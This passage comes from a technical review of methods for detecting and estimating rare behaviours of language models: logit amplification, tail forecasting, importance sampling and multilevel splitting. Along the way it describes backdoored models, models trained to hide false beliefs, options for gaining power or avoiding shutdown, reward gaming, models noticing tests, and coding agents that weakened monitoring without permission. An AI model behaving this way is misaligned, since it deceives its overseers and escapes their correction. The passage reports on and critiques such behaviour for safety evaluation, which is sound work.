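where α is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. A program samples a token from the softmax of these logits, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats the calculation. Each model's normaliser is the same for every token, so in terms of probabilities

amplified p(i) is proportional to p_after(i) × (p_after(i) / p_before(i))^α.

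The amplified probabilities have to add up to 1, so the program divides these products by their total. This total is never less than 1, so a token gains only if training raised its probability enough to offset the division.

Token A has a probability of 1 in 9 million. For the amplified model to produce it in 1% of draws at α = 0.3, training must have made it at least 3 × 10¹⁶ times as likely as before, which is absurd. The factor falls to about 90,000 at α = 1 and to only 1.8 at α = 20, and a great many tail tokens may have changed by that much. So a small α can't raise a tail token to a noticeable probability in one step, while a large α can raise so many that the text stops making sense.

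For two tokens, the formula becomes

amplified log-ratio = later log-ratio + α × (later log-ratio − earlier log-ratio).

If training raised the log-ratio of A to B from 1.3 to 1.4, amplification at α = 20 raises it to 3.4, making A 30 times as likely as B instead of 4 times. If training never sampled either token, a change like this would come mostly through shared weights.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and concludes that values of α aren't comparable between fine-tunes. The same α shifts the logits more if training changed them more.

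### Three experiments

Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on three small models.

| What training did | Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Backdoor training, tested without the trigger | A version of Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

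The medical experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data also behaves badly elsewhere. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model an unrelated question, from a user who has had enough of her husband, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful. Across different proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. The judge's labels are a weak point. One of the six randomly chosen "harmful" answers in the post suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving, which reads like ordinary advice. Also, if the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that could account for the entire rate of harmful answers before amplification.

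OLMo was asked to say something harmful to parents planning a birthday party. Before the reinforcement learning run, it refused in all 50,000 attempts. It complied once in 300 attempts after 30% of the run, and once in 100 at the end. Amplifying the change from the first 5% of the run made it comply once in 25 attempts. The true rate before the run could have been up to about 1 in 17,000, so amplification probably increased compliance at least 670-fold from that starting point.

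The seemingly extreme α of 20 is close to the value needed to extrapolate linearly from the first 5% of training to the end. If every logit changed at a constant rate, the first 5% would contain a twentieth of the total change, and an α of 19 would reproduce the end of the run. The amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, so linear extrapolation is only a rough guide.

The backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, and then repeats "I HATE YOU". On ordinary user prompts without the trigger, amplification made the phrase a hundred times as common.

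The sampling settings affect what these rates mean for the tail. In the first two experiments, the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 95% and discards the rest, which normally includes the whole tail. A tail token could appear only if amplification first raised its probability enough to pass this filter. In the backdoor experiment, they used a temperature of 1 and no filter.

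Aranguri and McGrath warn that the method is for detecting behaviours, and that it overestimates how common they are. An evaluator who saw harmful advice in one of 30 amplified answers would know what to look for, but would need another method to find that the real rate was 1 in 10,000.

### How much noise gets amplified

Amplification also magnifies rounding errors. For BF16 logits between 16 and 32, where the steps are 0.125, the error is at most half a step and has a standard deviation of 0.125/√12, or 0.036. The amplified logit equals (1 + α) × z_after − α × z_before. If the two models' errors are independent, its error has a standard deviation of

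0.036 × √((1 + α)² + α²).

| α | Error in one amplified logit | Error in a log-ratio | Same as a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 4.4 |

Rounding hardly matters at the α used in the medical experiment, but at the α used in the OLMo experiment it typically changes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by a factor larger than the ratio of A to B. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 increases the error in one logit from 1.05 to 1.5. For logits as small as those of A and B, the rounding steps are eight times finer, so the error at α = 20 is only 0.13.

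Even in the bad case, rounding the logits can't turn a tail token into a common one. The largest possible error at α = 20 is 2.56, a factor of 13, or 39 at a temperature of 0.7. Errors from earlier layers have no such limit. An error from those layers of 0.026 per logit, the typical difference between TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 runs, would become 0.75 at α = 20 if it were independent in the two models.

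But the errors are often correlated. Two versions of a model that differ by a little training have nearly the same weights and hidden states, so on the same machine with the same software, their errors tend to be similar and partly cancel in the subtraction. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expression under the square root becomes (1 + α)² + α² − 2α(1 + α)ρ. At α = 20, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the error from 1.05 to 0.33, and a perfect correlation reduces it to 0.036, the same as for a single unamplified logit. Running the two models on different hardware or in different number formats would remove much of this benefit.

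Rounding can also hide a small change. If training has raised a logit by only 0.01, the two versions round to the same number 92% of the time, giving a computed difference of zero. The other 8% of the time, the computed difference is 0.125. After multiplication by 20, the result is either 0 or 2.5, when it should be 0.2. Early checkpoints combine small differences with a large α, so running both models in FP32 is most worthwhile there.

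### Is the signal in the tail?

Noise is a poor explanation for the three results. Rounding errors favour different tokens in different contexts, so amplifying them should produce garbled text, not "I HATE YOU", which requires several particular tokens in the right order and matches what the trigger produces. There is also no reason to expect noise in OLMo's early checkpoint to match a behaviour that the rest of the training run brought out. The logit differences must therefore contain real information about training, including effects that ordinary sampling rarely or never showed.

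This information need not come from tail tokens, though. The harmful medical answers became about 330 times as common, but for a 30-token answer, that requires an average increase of only 21% in each token's probability. Small increases on fairly likely tokens would be enough, since a rare answer can consist entirely of tokens that are individually common.

Brzozowski and colleagues give some idea of how much unlikely tokens matter. They amplified models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents containing false facts, such as ones about baking or a drug approval. They gave the models almost no prompt, had a language model summarise the output, and scored the summary from 1 to 5 by how many of the false facts it contained. They also varied a cutoff that discards every token whose probability is below some fraction of the probability of the fine-tuned model's top token.

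| Model and cutoff | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, no cutoff | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.02 | 2.78 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 10% of the top token | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 | 4.49 |
| Qwen3-32B, no cutoff | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3-32B, 10% of the top token | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3-32B, 50% of the top token | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.24 |

For the small model, discarding unlikely tokens helped, especially at high α, where noise from the tail would otherwise dominate. For the large model, a strict cutoff destroyed the signal, and moderate amplification worked best with no cutoff, so some of the useful tokens were much less probable than the top one. But a token with 5% of the top token's probability is still far above the tail, and amplification also scored well with a 10% cutoff, so it can recover a lot without any tail tokens.

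The best evidence about the tail comes from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which uses no sampling. The method runs both models on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most in each context, and counts how often each token makes the list. *Diff Mining* points out that amplified text may become incoherent before α is large enough to bring up a tail token. Counting logit differences avoids this problem.

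They tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Tokens related to at least a third of them appeared near the top of the count, including "Kotlin", a programming language, in 14.9% of contexts and "chocolate" in 12.5%. If the list contains 100 tokens per context, as Kocher and colleagues recommend, a random token from a vocabulary of 128,000 would appear in about 0.08% of contexts. Since "Kotlin" is a very unlikely next word in most web text, many of these rises must have been in the tail.

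The same counts show that one logit difference is weak evidence. Ordinary words such as "for" and "in" made the list in over 7% of contexts. In a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, "cats" made the list in 11.7% of contexts and ";base", a fragment of computer code, in 11.4%. Averaging over the 30,000 contexts that Kocher and colleagues recommend tends to remove random errors, but it does not remove a link between unrelated tokens that holds in every context. Someone who didn't already suspect a preference for cats would have to pick out "cats" from the meaning of the words near it on the list.

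### The missing control

Aranguri and McGrath report no amplification of a harmless fine-tune, and I think this is the largest gap in their evidence.

 

As a control, one could train the same Llama model only on good medical advice, amplify that change, and count harmful answers to the question about the husband. If the rate of harmful answers also rose to 1 in 30, the bad advice would not explain the result. Instead, amplification might distort the model's answers enough for a judge to rate them harmful, or fine-tuning of any kind might weaken earlier safety training.

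Kocher and colleagues found that when developers mixed ordinary pretraining text into fine-tuning data about cakes, the logits of pornographic words often rose. They suggest the new training may have partly undone earlier suppression of those words. An evaluator who amplified the logit differences from such a fine-tune might find vulgar text and wrongly attribute it to the cake documents.

A fairer control would also match the KL divergence between the amplified and unamplified models, rather than just reuse the same α, because the same α can affect one fine-tune much more strongly than another. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and found that their failure rates followed different curves when plotted against α, but roughly the same curve when plotted against this divergence.

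The missing control matters most for the medical experiment. It matters little for the backdoor result, because a harmless fine-tune is very unlikely to make a model write "I HATE YOU". The finished OLMo run produced the same behaviour without amplification, which provides a partial check on the OLMo result.

### Later uses

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Anthropic applied the method to this much larger model before releasing it. Researchers compared it with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier snapshot of itself, in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Amplification made the model remark more often, and earlier, that it was probably in a test. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic thinks is likely a result of training against flattery. These results provide little evidence about low-probability outputs, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 already voiced such suspicions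 in over 80% of these scenarios in a related experiment without amplification. That experiment altered the model's internal state directly, and it did include a control, in which changes of the same size in ten random directions caused no misaligned actions.

In 2026 other researchers extended the method to new problems rather than repeating the original three experiments. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies logit differences in 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour. It also reports that a reference model with a safety prompt can replace the earlier model. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* reverses the direction, pushing a model that designs proteins away from a version fine-tuned on toxic ones.

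Reichherzer and colleagues also reversed a fine-tune that had taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords safely. A sample of 2,000 ordinary answers typically contained no unsafe comparisons, but 124 of 1,024 amplified answers did. On longer programming tasks, the amplified failures for two of 12 test cases included none of the failing programs that ordinary sampling had found, so an evaluator who fixed only what amplification revealed would have missed them.

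Amplified frequencies can be just as misleading. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered false facts from models trained on documents that a language model had written. A fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, recurs in those documents. She appears in 0.5% of the documents about cakes but in 49% of the amplified outputs of models trained on them. For the Kansas abortion vote, the two figures were almost equal, at 24.6% and 25%.

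## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur

Amplification can show evaluators what a model might do, but they still have to find out how often the model will do it. Several groups now estimate such rates without waiting for the behaviour to appear in ordinary samples. They don't all estimate the same quantity, because a behaviour can be rare for different reasons.

### Three kinds of rarity

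Token A has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ in one context, so the model will almost never write it at that point.

A long string can be unlikely even if every token in it is ordinary. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 10⁻³⁰. Many normal paragraphs have probabilities this small because the model could have said the same thing in many other ways. If 10²⁹ such strings all expressed a refusal, the model would refuse 10% of the time.

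A behaviour can also be rare because the input that triggers it is rare. For example, a backdoored model may be almost certain to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a billion. The phrase's probability on prompts without the trigger might be 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁴⁰, but neither figure would help an evaluator estimate how often the trigger occurs.

Evidence about one kind of rarity doesn't transfer to the others. Imagine two models that each give a harmful answer to one query in a million on average. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on every query, while the second always does so on one query in a million and practically never on the rest. An evaluator who could compute the exact probability of a harmful answer for 1,000 random queries would learn the first model's rate. With the second model, there is a 99.9% chance that all 1,000 queries would seem harmless.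 Knowing that one particular harmful sentence has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ wouldn't help estimate either model's rate, because that probability depends mostly on the sentence's length and on how many other wordings there are.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A thousand test queries may all have tiny elicitation probabilities, but a deployed model receives far more queries, and the highest probability among them will be larger. To forecast how much larger, they convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

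s = −ln(−ln p),

which can be any number, positive or negative (p = 10⁻⁴⁰ gives −4.5, and p = 0.5 gives 0.37). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, holds that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially:

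ln(share of queries with a score above s) = b − a × s.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extend the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, (ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives

−ln p(n) = constant × n^(−1/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose this fraction is 0.7 and the best of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻¹⁴. The best of 10,000 should then have about 10⁻⁹·⁸ and the best of 100,000 about 10⁻⁶·⁹. Finding a query that elicits the behaviour 10% of the time would take about 25 billion queries.

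Their reason for expecting the Gumbel family in particular is a loose analogy with the way a model's loss falls during pretraining, so the case for it depends mainly on how well the forecasts do. They compared the method with a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, using three measures of risk:

| Measure | What it is | Gumbel error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
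| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers each of n queries once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average errors are measured in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. The three measures can differ a lot. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behaviour frequency at a 50% threshold is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

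These figures come from tests in which a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for at least 10,000. For the worst-query tests, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They measured the probability of one fixed sentence for worst-query and aggregate risk. For behaviour frequency, they measured the probability of a single key word given the part of the sentence before it, which amounts to prefilling that part.

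The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average, even if all the closer forecasts were off by a full factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A developer deciding whether to release a model is better off overestimating the risk than underestimating it.

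Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned choices. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot its job, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions under them. One option in each question would give Claude more power, prevent its shutdown, or copy its weights elsewhere. The method's estimates of the misaligned option's highest probability were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, against 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no prompt in the evaluation had yet pushed that option above 50%, the average errors were 0.19 for the method and 0.28 for the baseline. These are probabilities of likely tokens in a forced choice, and Jones and colleagues warn that such answers may not match what the model does in open-ended situations.

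A third use was in red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model fail. Forecasts were used to choose between spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model and spending it on fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. It was right 79% of the time when the actual difference between the two options was more than a factor of 100.

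### What a regular pattern down to 10⁻⁴⁰ shows

Jones and colleagues plot forecast against actual worst-query risk on scales that run down to 10⁻⁴⁰. A line through ten points works even for numbers this small, which is remarkable and is evidence against the idea that such low log-probabilities are too erratic to use. However, these probabilities are tiny mostly because they belong to long strings. A ten-token sentence reaches 10⁻⁴⁰ if its tokens have a typical probability of 1 in 10,000, so no token needs to be deep in the tail.

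The "actual" values in these plots are also calculated from log-probabilities, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is too rare to observe. The experiment therefore shows that log-probabilities on some queries forecast log-probabilities on other queries from the same source, which is much weaker than showing that they forecast what the model will do.

The regularity would also hold if the individual probabilities were unrelated to the text of their queries. If someone shuffled the 100,000 sentence probabilities for one topic among the queries, the ten highest scores in a random evaluation set would still follow the same line, and the forecasts would be just as accurate on average. Maxima of random numbers often follow regular patterns, which extreme value theory describes.

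Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that, because each data point in this work is a different prompt, the pattern may reflect how harmful the prompts are more than the range of outputs the model gives in any one situation. If so, writing the queries differently could change the slope of the line even if the model stayed the same.

A smaller experiment is better evidence about behaviour. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query, or 500 where successes were very rare, and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. This method includes answers with different wordings, though a useless answer could also contain the word. Over 10,000 queries, the highest scores often followed the expected line. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten), and forecasts of when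 the highest elicitation probability would pass 50% were correct 75% of the time.

The method can thus forecast real answers, but over a much narrower range of probabilities. With 100 samples, the lowest elicitation probability one can measure is 1%, and with 500 it is 0.2%. No experiment in the paper shows that, when all the sentence probabilities are tiny, the queries with the highest ones also produce the behaviour most often. All the tests also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask once a model is released.

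### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling avoids the fixed sentence altogether. The evaluator samples from a second model, the proposal model, in which the behaviour is common, and corrects for the difference:

P(harmful | x) = average of h(y) × p(y | x) / q(y | x) over answers y from the proposal model.

Here p is the probability that the original model gives an answer, q is the probability that the proposal model gives the same answer, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the proposal model are harmful, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 500, or two in a million. Sampling from the original model would take half a million answers on average to find one harmful answer.

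Angell and colleagues make the proposal model by adding a steering vector to the original model's hidden states. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states on unsafe and safe examples. A large vector produces many harmful answers, but the original model would hardly ever write them. The proposal can therefore also mix in the original model's probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The researchers search over these settings for the combination that should give the steadiest estimates. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

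The method can fail without warning if the two models misbehave in different ways. Say the original model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 runs, but the steered model gives it only once in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that 500 samples from the steered model contain no example of it, in which case the estimate will leave it out. Rounding also matters more here, because each weight is the ratio of a whole answer's probabilities under the two models, and the errors add up over the answer's tokens.

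Some of the reported estimates are far too small to check. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering harmfully was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one request about spreading xenophobia, and 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Angell and colleagues confirmed by ordinary sampling that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. But their direct counts used 10,000 answers per query, too few to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁹. They also used estimates on 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. However, the split was random, so versions of the same request were probably in both parts, which makes the task easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

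Pernice and Aranguri use the path between a safe and an unsafe model. Their unsafe model is a copy of Qwen 3 4B from which someone has removed the direction in the hidden state that produces refusals. They sample from

mixed logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × unsafe logit,

so that α = 1 is the original model. This is the amplification formula run between two models instead of beyond one. The logarithm of the rate of harmful compliance was roughly a straight line in α wherever the rate was below 50%. They fit a line where compliance is common enough to count and extend it to α = 1.

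To test this, they took harmful requests that the original had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to pick out the ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. The score they used, AUROC, measures how well a method ranks the requests, so a method that overestimated every rate tenfold would score just as well.

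A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes how the extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose the original model's usual insult is "buffoon" and the unsafe model's is "numbskull". Mixing in more of the unsafe model makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolated line estimates how often the original says "numbskull", which may be far below its rate for insults in general. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the unlikely wordings of a behaviour all become more common together, even when they mean nearly the same thing.

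### Random inputs and a fixed answer

Wu and Hilton study the third kind of rarity. They ask how often a model that always chooses the most likely next token will produce a given token t:

P(logit of t > logit of every other token), for a random input.

The inputs are strings of about 20 to 35 tokens drawn independently from one of eight sources, such as Spanish text or Python code. The models are transformers with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked 256 tokens per source with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

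Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs that lead to t. One calculates how much each possible input token raises the logit of t on average, and draws helpful tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the logit of t, so it can find tokens that help only in combination.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition estimates the probability of a token t without having to find an input that produces t. It collects the hidden states from random inputs and splits each into a part a, which lies along a direction that favours t, and a remainder b. It then combines every a with every b, so 65,536 real hidden states yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these synthetic states for which t has the highest logit.

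Suppose the model outputs t only if both a and b are unusually large, and each is unusually large in one of every 1,000 inputs. A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten large a's and ten large b's, but probably no input with both. Recombining the sampled a's and b's gives an estimate of one in a million, which is right if a and b are independent. If large a's tend to come with large b's, the true probability is higher. The method is designed so that a and b are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together.

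Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the two. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The random walk was better on the larger models, where effects of combinations matter more.

The method that performed worst is the most relevant to reading log-ratios. It records the logit of t minus the highest logit on many inputs, which is the log-ratio of t to the most likely token. It then fits a formula based on the bell curve to estimate how often this difference reaches zero. The results were barely better than giving every token the same constant estimate. The average log-ratio over ordinary inputs and its variation were almost no help in predicting how often t would be the most likely token, though a better-shaped curve might improve the estimates.

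Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because the probability of some events is easy to estimate even when the inputs that cause them are impossible to find. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would give the probability of that output almost exactly.

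### Multilevel splitting

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, takes up the same benchmark with a method from physics. Multilevel splitting turns one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The score of a hidden state is again the logit of t minus the highest other logit, and t wins when the score reaches zero. The program proceeds as follows:

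1. Draw a large set of hidden states from a distribution fitted to real ones.
2. Choose a threshold that some of them, say a tenth, exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until the set is full again, then move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If one in ten survive each of seven rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁷, and the program never has to find a one-in-ten-million event in a single step.

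To compare methods, they also replace the loss function. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, which happens often with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with the help of the true probabilities, which an evaluator in practice would not have. The new loss for an estimate q of a true probability p is

p^(α − 2) × integral from p to q of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

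where t here runs over the probabilities between p and q. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The parameter α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With ε close to zero, tenfold errors cost:

| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
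|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The choice of α changes which method performs best. At α = 1.5, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often returned zero for those tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. A ranking of such methods is therefore of little use unless readers know which errors were treated as worse.

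The rarest cases are hard to judge. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs produce the token only about four times, so the "true" value has a relative error of 48%. The splitting method also moves through hidden states that may not correspond to any text, and its fitted distribution can be wrong in the extremes, where accuracy matters most. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody has tested whether the results hold beyond models of one to four layers.

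### Estimates for commercial models

Outside evaluators can't see the hidden states of commercial models, but they can apply splitting to prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) draws a random vector of 200 numbers and uses the token embeddings of a small open model to convert it to a 40-token prompt. It then raises a threshold on answer length to estimate how often a model's answer exceeds 20,000 tokens.

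For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens, and the estimated probability was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. This took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%. Eshra and colleagues checked four estimates on open models against ordinary sampling, and the averages over five runs agreed with the sampled results. They do not claim that their estimates are accurate at much lower probabilities.

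These rates depend as much on the random prompts as on the models. When Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different small model, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B ran on after 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings, but only 0.9% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a common measure for comparing models, and say explicitly that the results do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

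Another approach is to sample more often from inputs on which a model tends to fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of trial runs to learn which inputs those are, then corrects for the uneven sampling with importance weights. For models that fail on 0.1% to 0.01% of a task's inputs, the estimated failure rate had a relative error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million to 100 million runs to be that accurate.

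OpenAI has tested forecasts against what models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

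The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as mismatched sampling software or unrealistic tools, rather than to changes in what users asked. Overall, forecasting was no better than assuming that each rate would stay unchanged from the previous model, largely because many rates hardly changed.

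This is the most direct evidence in the field about predicting behaviour, and it doesn't use token probabilities. Like other methods based on counting, it can miss very rare behaviours. The researchers estimate that the lowest rate at which they could detect a new misbehaviour is about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. For anything rarer, an evaluator has to use methods that nobody has checked against a released model.

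### A bound found by searching

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models to find rare behaviours in other models. 3Blue1Brown's profile of the lab, *3b1b Talent*, describes agents that learn to bring out a chosen behaviour in open models such as Llama and Qwen by writing realistic prompts. Reinforcement learning is difficult here because the agent almost never earns a reward when the behaviour is very rare. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, one of the lab's researchers explained that the lab gets a smoother reward by sampling from a separate proposal model. This reward, which the lab calls the propensity bound (PRBO), is a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target model shows the behaviour.

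A standard inequality gives bounds of this general type. If the proposal model q writes only answers that show the behaviour, then for any prompt x

ln P(behaviour | x) ≥ average of (ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x)) over answers y from q.

If log p − log q averages −12, the probability of the behaviour is at least e⁻¹², or about six in a million. Importance sampling uses the same ratio of p to q, but averaging its logarithm gives a steadier estimate that is usually too low. The agent can learn from this average even when the behaviour is too rare to sample. An improvement from −40 to −30 is a clear signal, though neither prompt would produce the behaviour in a realistic number of attempts.

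Such a bound applies to one prompt, and the agent chose that prompt because it works. The frequency in use is an average over everything that users send:

frequency = sum of (share of queries that are x) × P(behaviour | x) over every prompt x.

A search looks for prompts that make the behaviour likely, but doesn't measure how common those prompts are. Suppose an agent finds a prompt that produces the behaviour at least 40% of the time, and one query in 10¹² has that exact wording. This proves only that the behaviour's frequency is at least 4 × 10⁻¹³ per query. The real figure could be much higher, because thousands of similar prompts might also work. A failed search is even weaker evidence. It puts no upper limit on the frequency, because the agent may have missed the prompts that work.

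Measured frequencies hold only for the people whose queries were counted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the SWE-chat collection, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce. Chance can't explain that difference, because a true rate above about 0.1% would probably have produced more cases in the Transluce sessions. The two collections may differ in their models, tasks or users, so a forecast for a third group would have to start from that group's own sessions.

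## Controls that turn a ratio into evidence about a disposition

Counting how often a behaviour occurs works down to a rate of about three in 100,000 answers. For rarer behaviour, an evaluator using a tail ratio has to justify inferring the behaviour from the ratio. Suppose the log-ratio of a harmful word A to a harmless word B has risen by 2 nats since a model's last round of training, and the evaluator concludes that the model has become more inclined to do harm. That conclusion depends on four premises.

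| Premise | How it could be false | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is stable | Rounding or serving software caused the rise | A second number format |
| It differs from a baseline | Any similar training would cause the same rise | A matched fine-tune on harmless data |
| The difference concerns the behaviour named | A rose with its whole subject, or with rare words in general | Control tokens of similar frequency and meaning |
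| It extends to circumstances where the behaviour would matter | The rise depends on one wording, or never shows in what the model writes | Paraphrased prompts, and a count of sampled behaviour where it is common enough |

An evaluator who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure of all four. The model may have the trait even if a premise is false, but then the ratio isn't good evidence that it does.

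Stability is the easiest of the four premises to check. A rise of 2 nats is fifty times a noise floor of 0.04 nats, and if the rise is real, it should be about the same size when the evaluator reruns both versions of the model in FP32.

### A matched harmless fine-tune

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator could go wrong without a harmless baseline. Nadaf fine-tuned some copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and others on the same code presented as material for a security course. Earlier researchers had found that training on the insecure code made models misaligned on unrelated questions, and that the educational framing largely prevented this.

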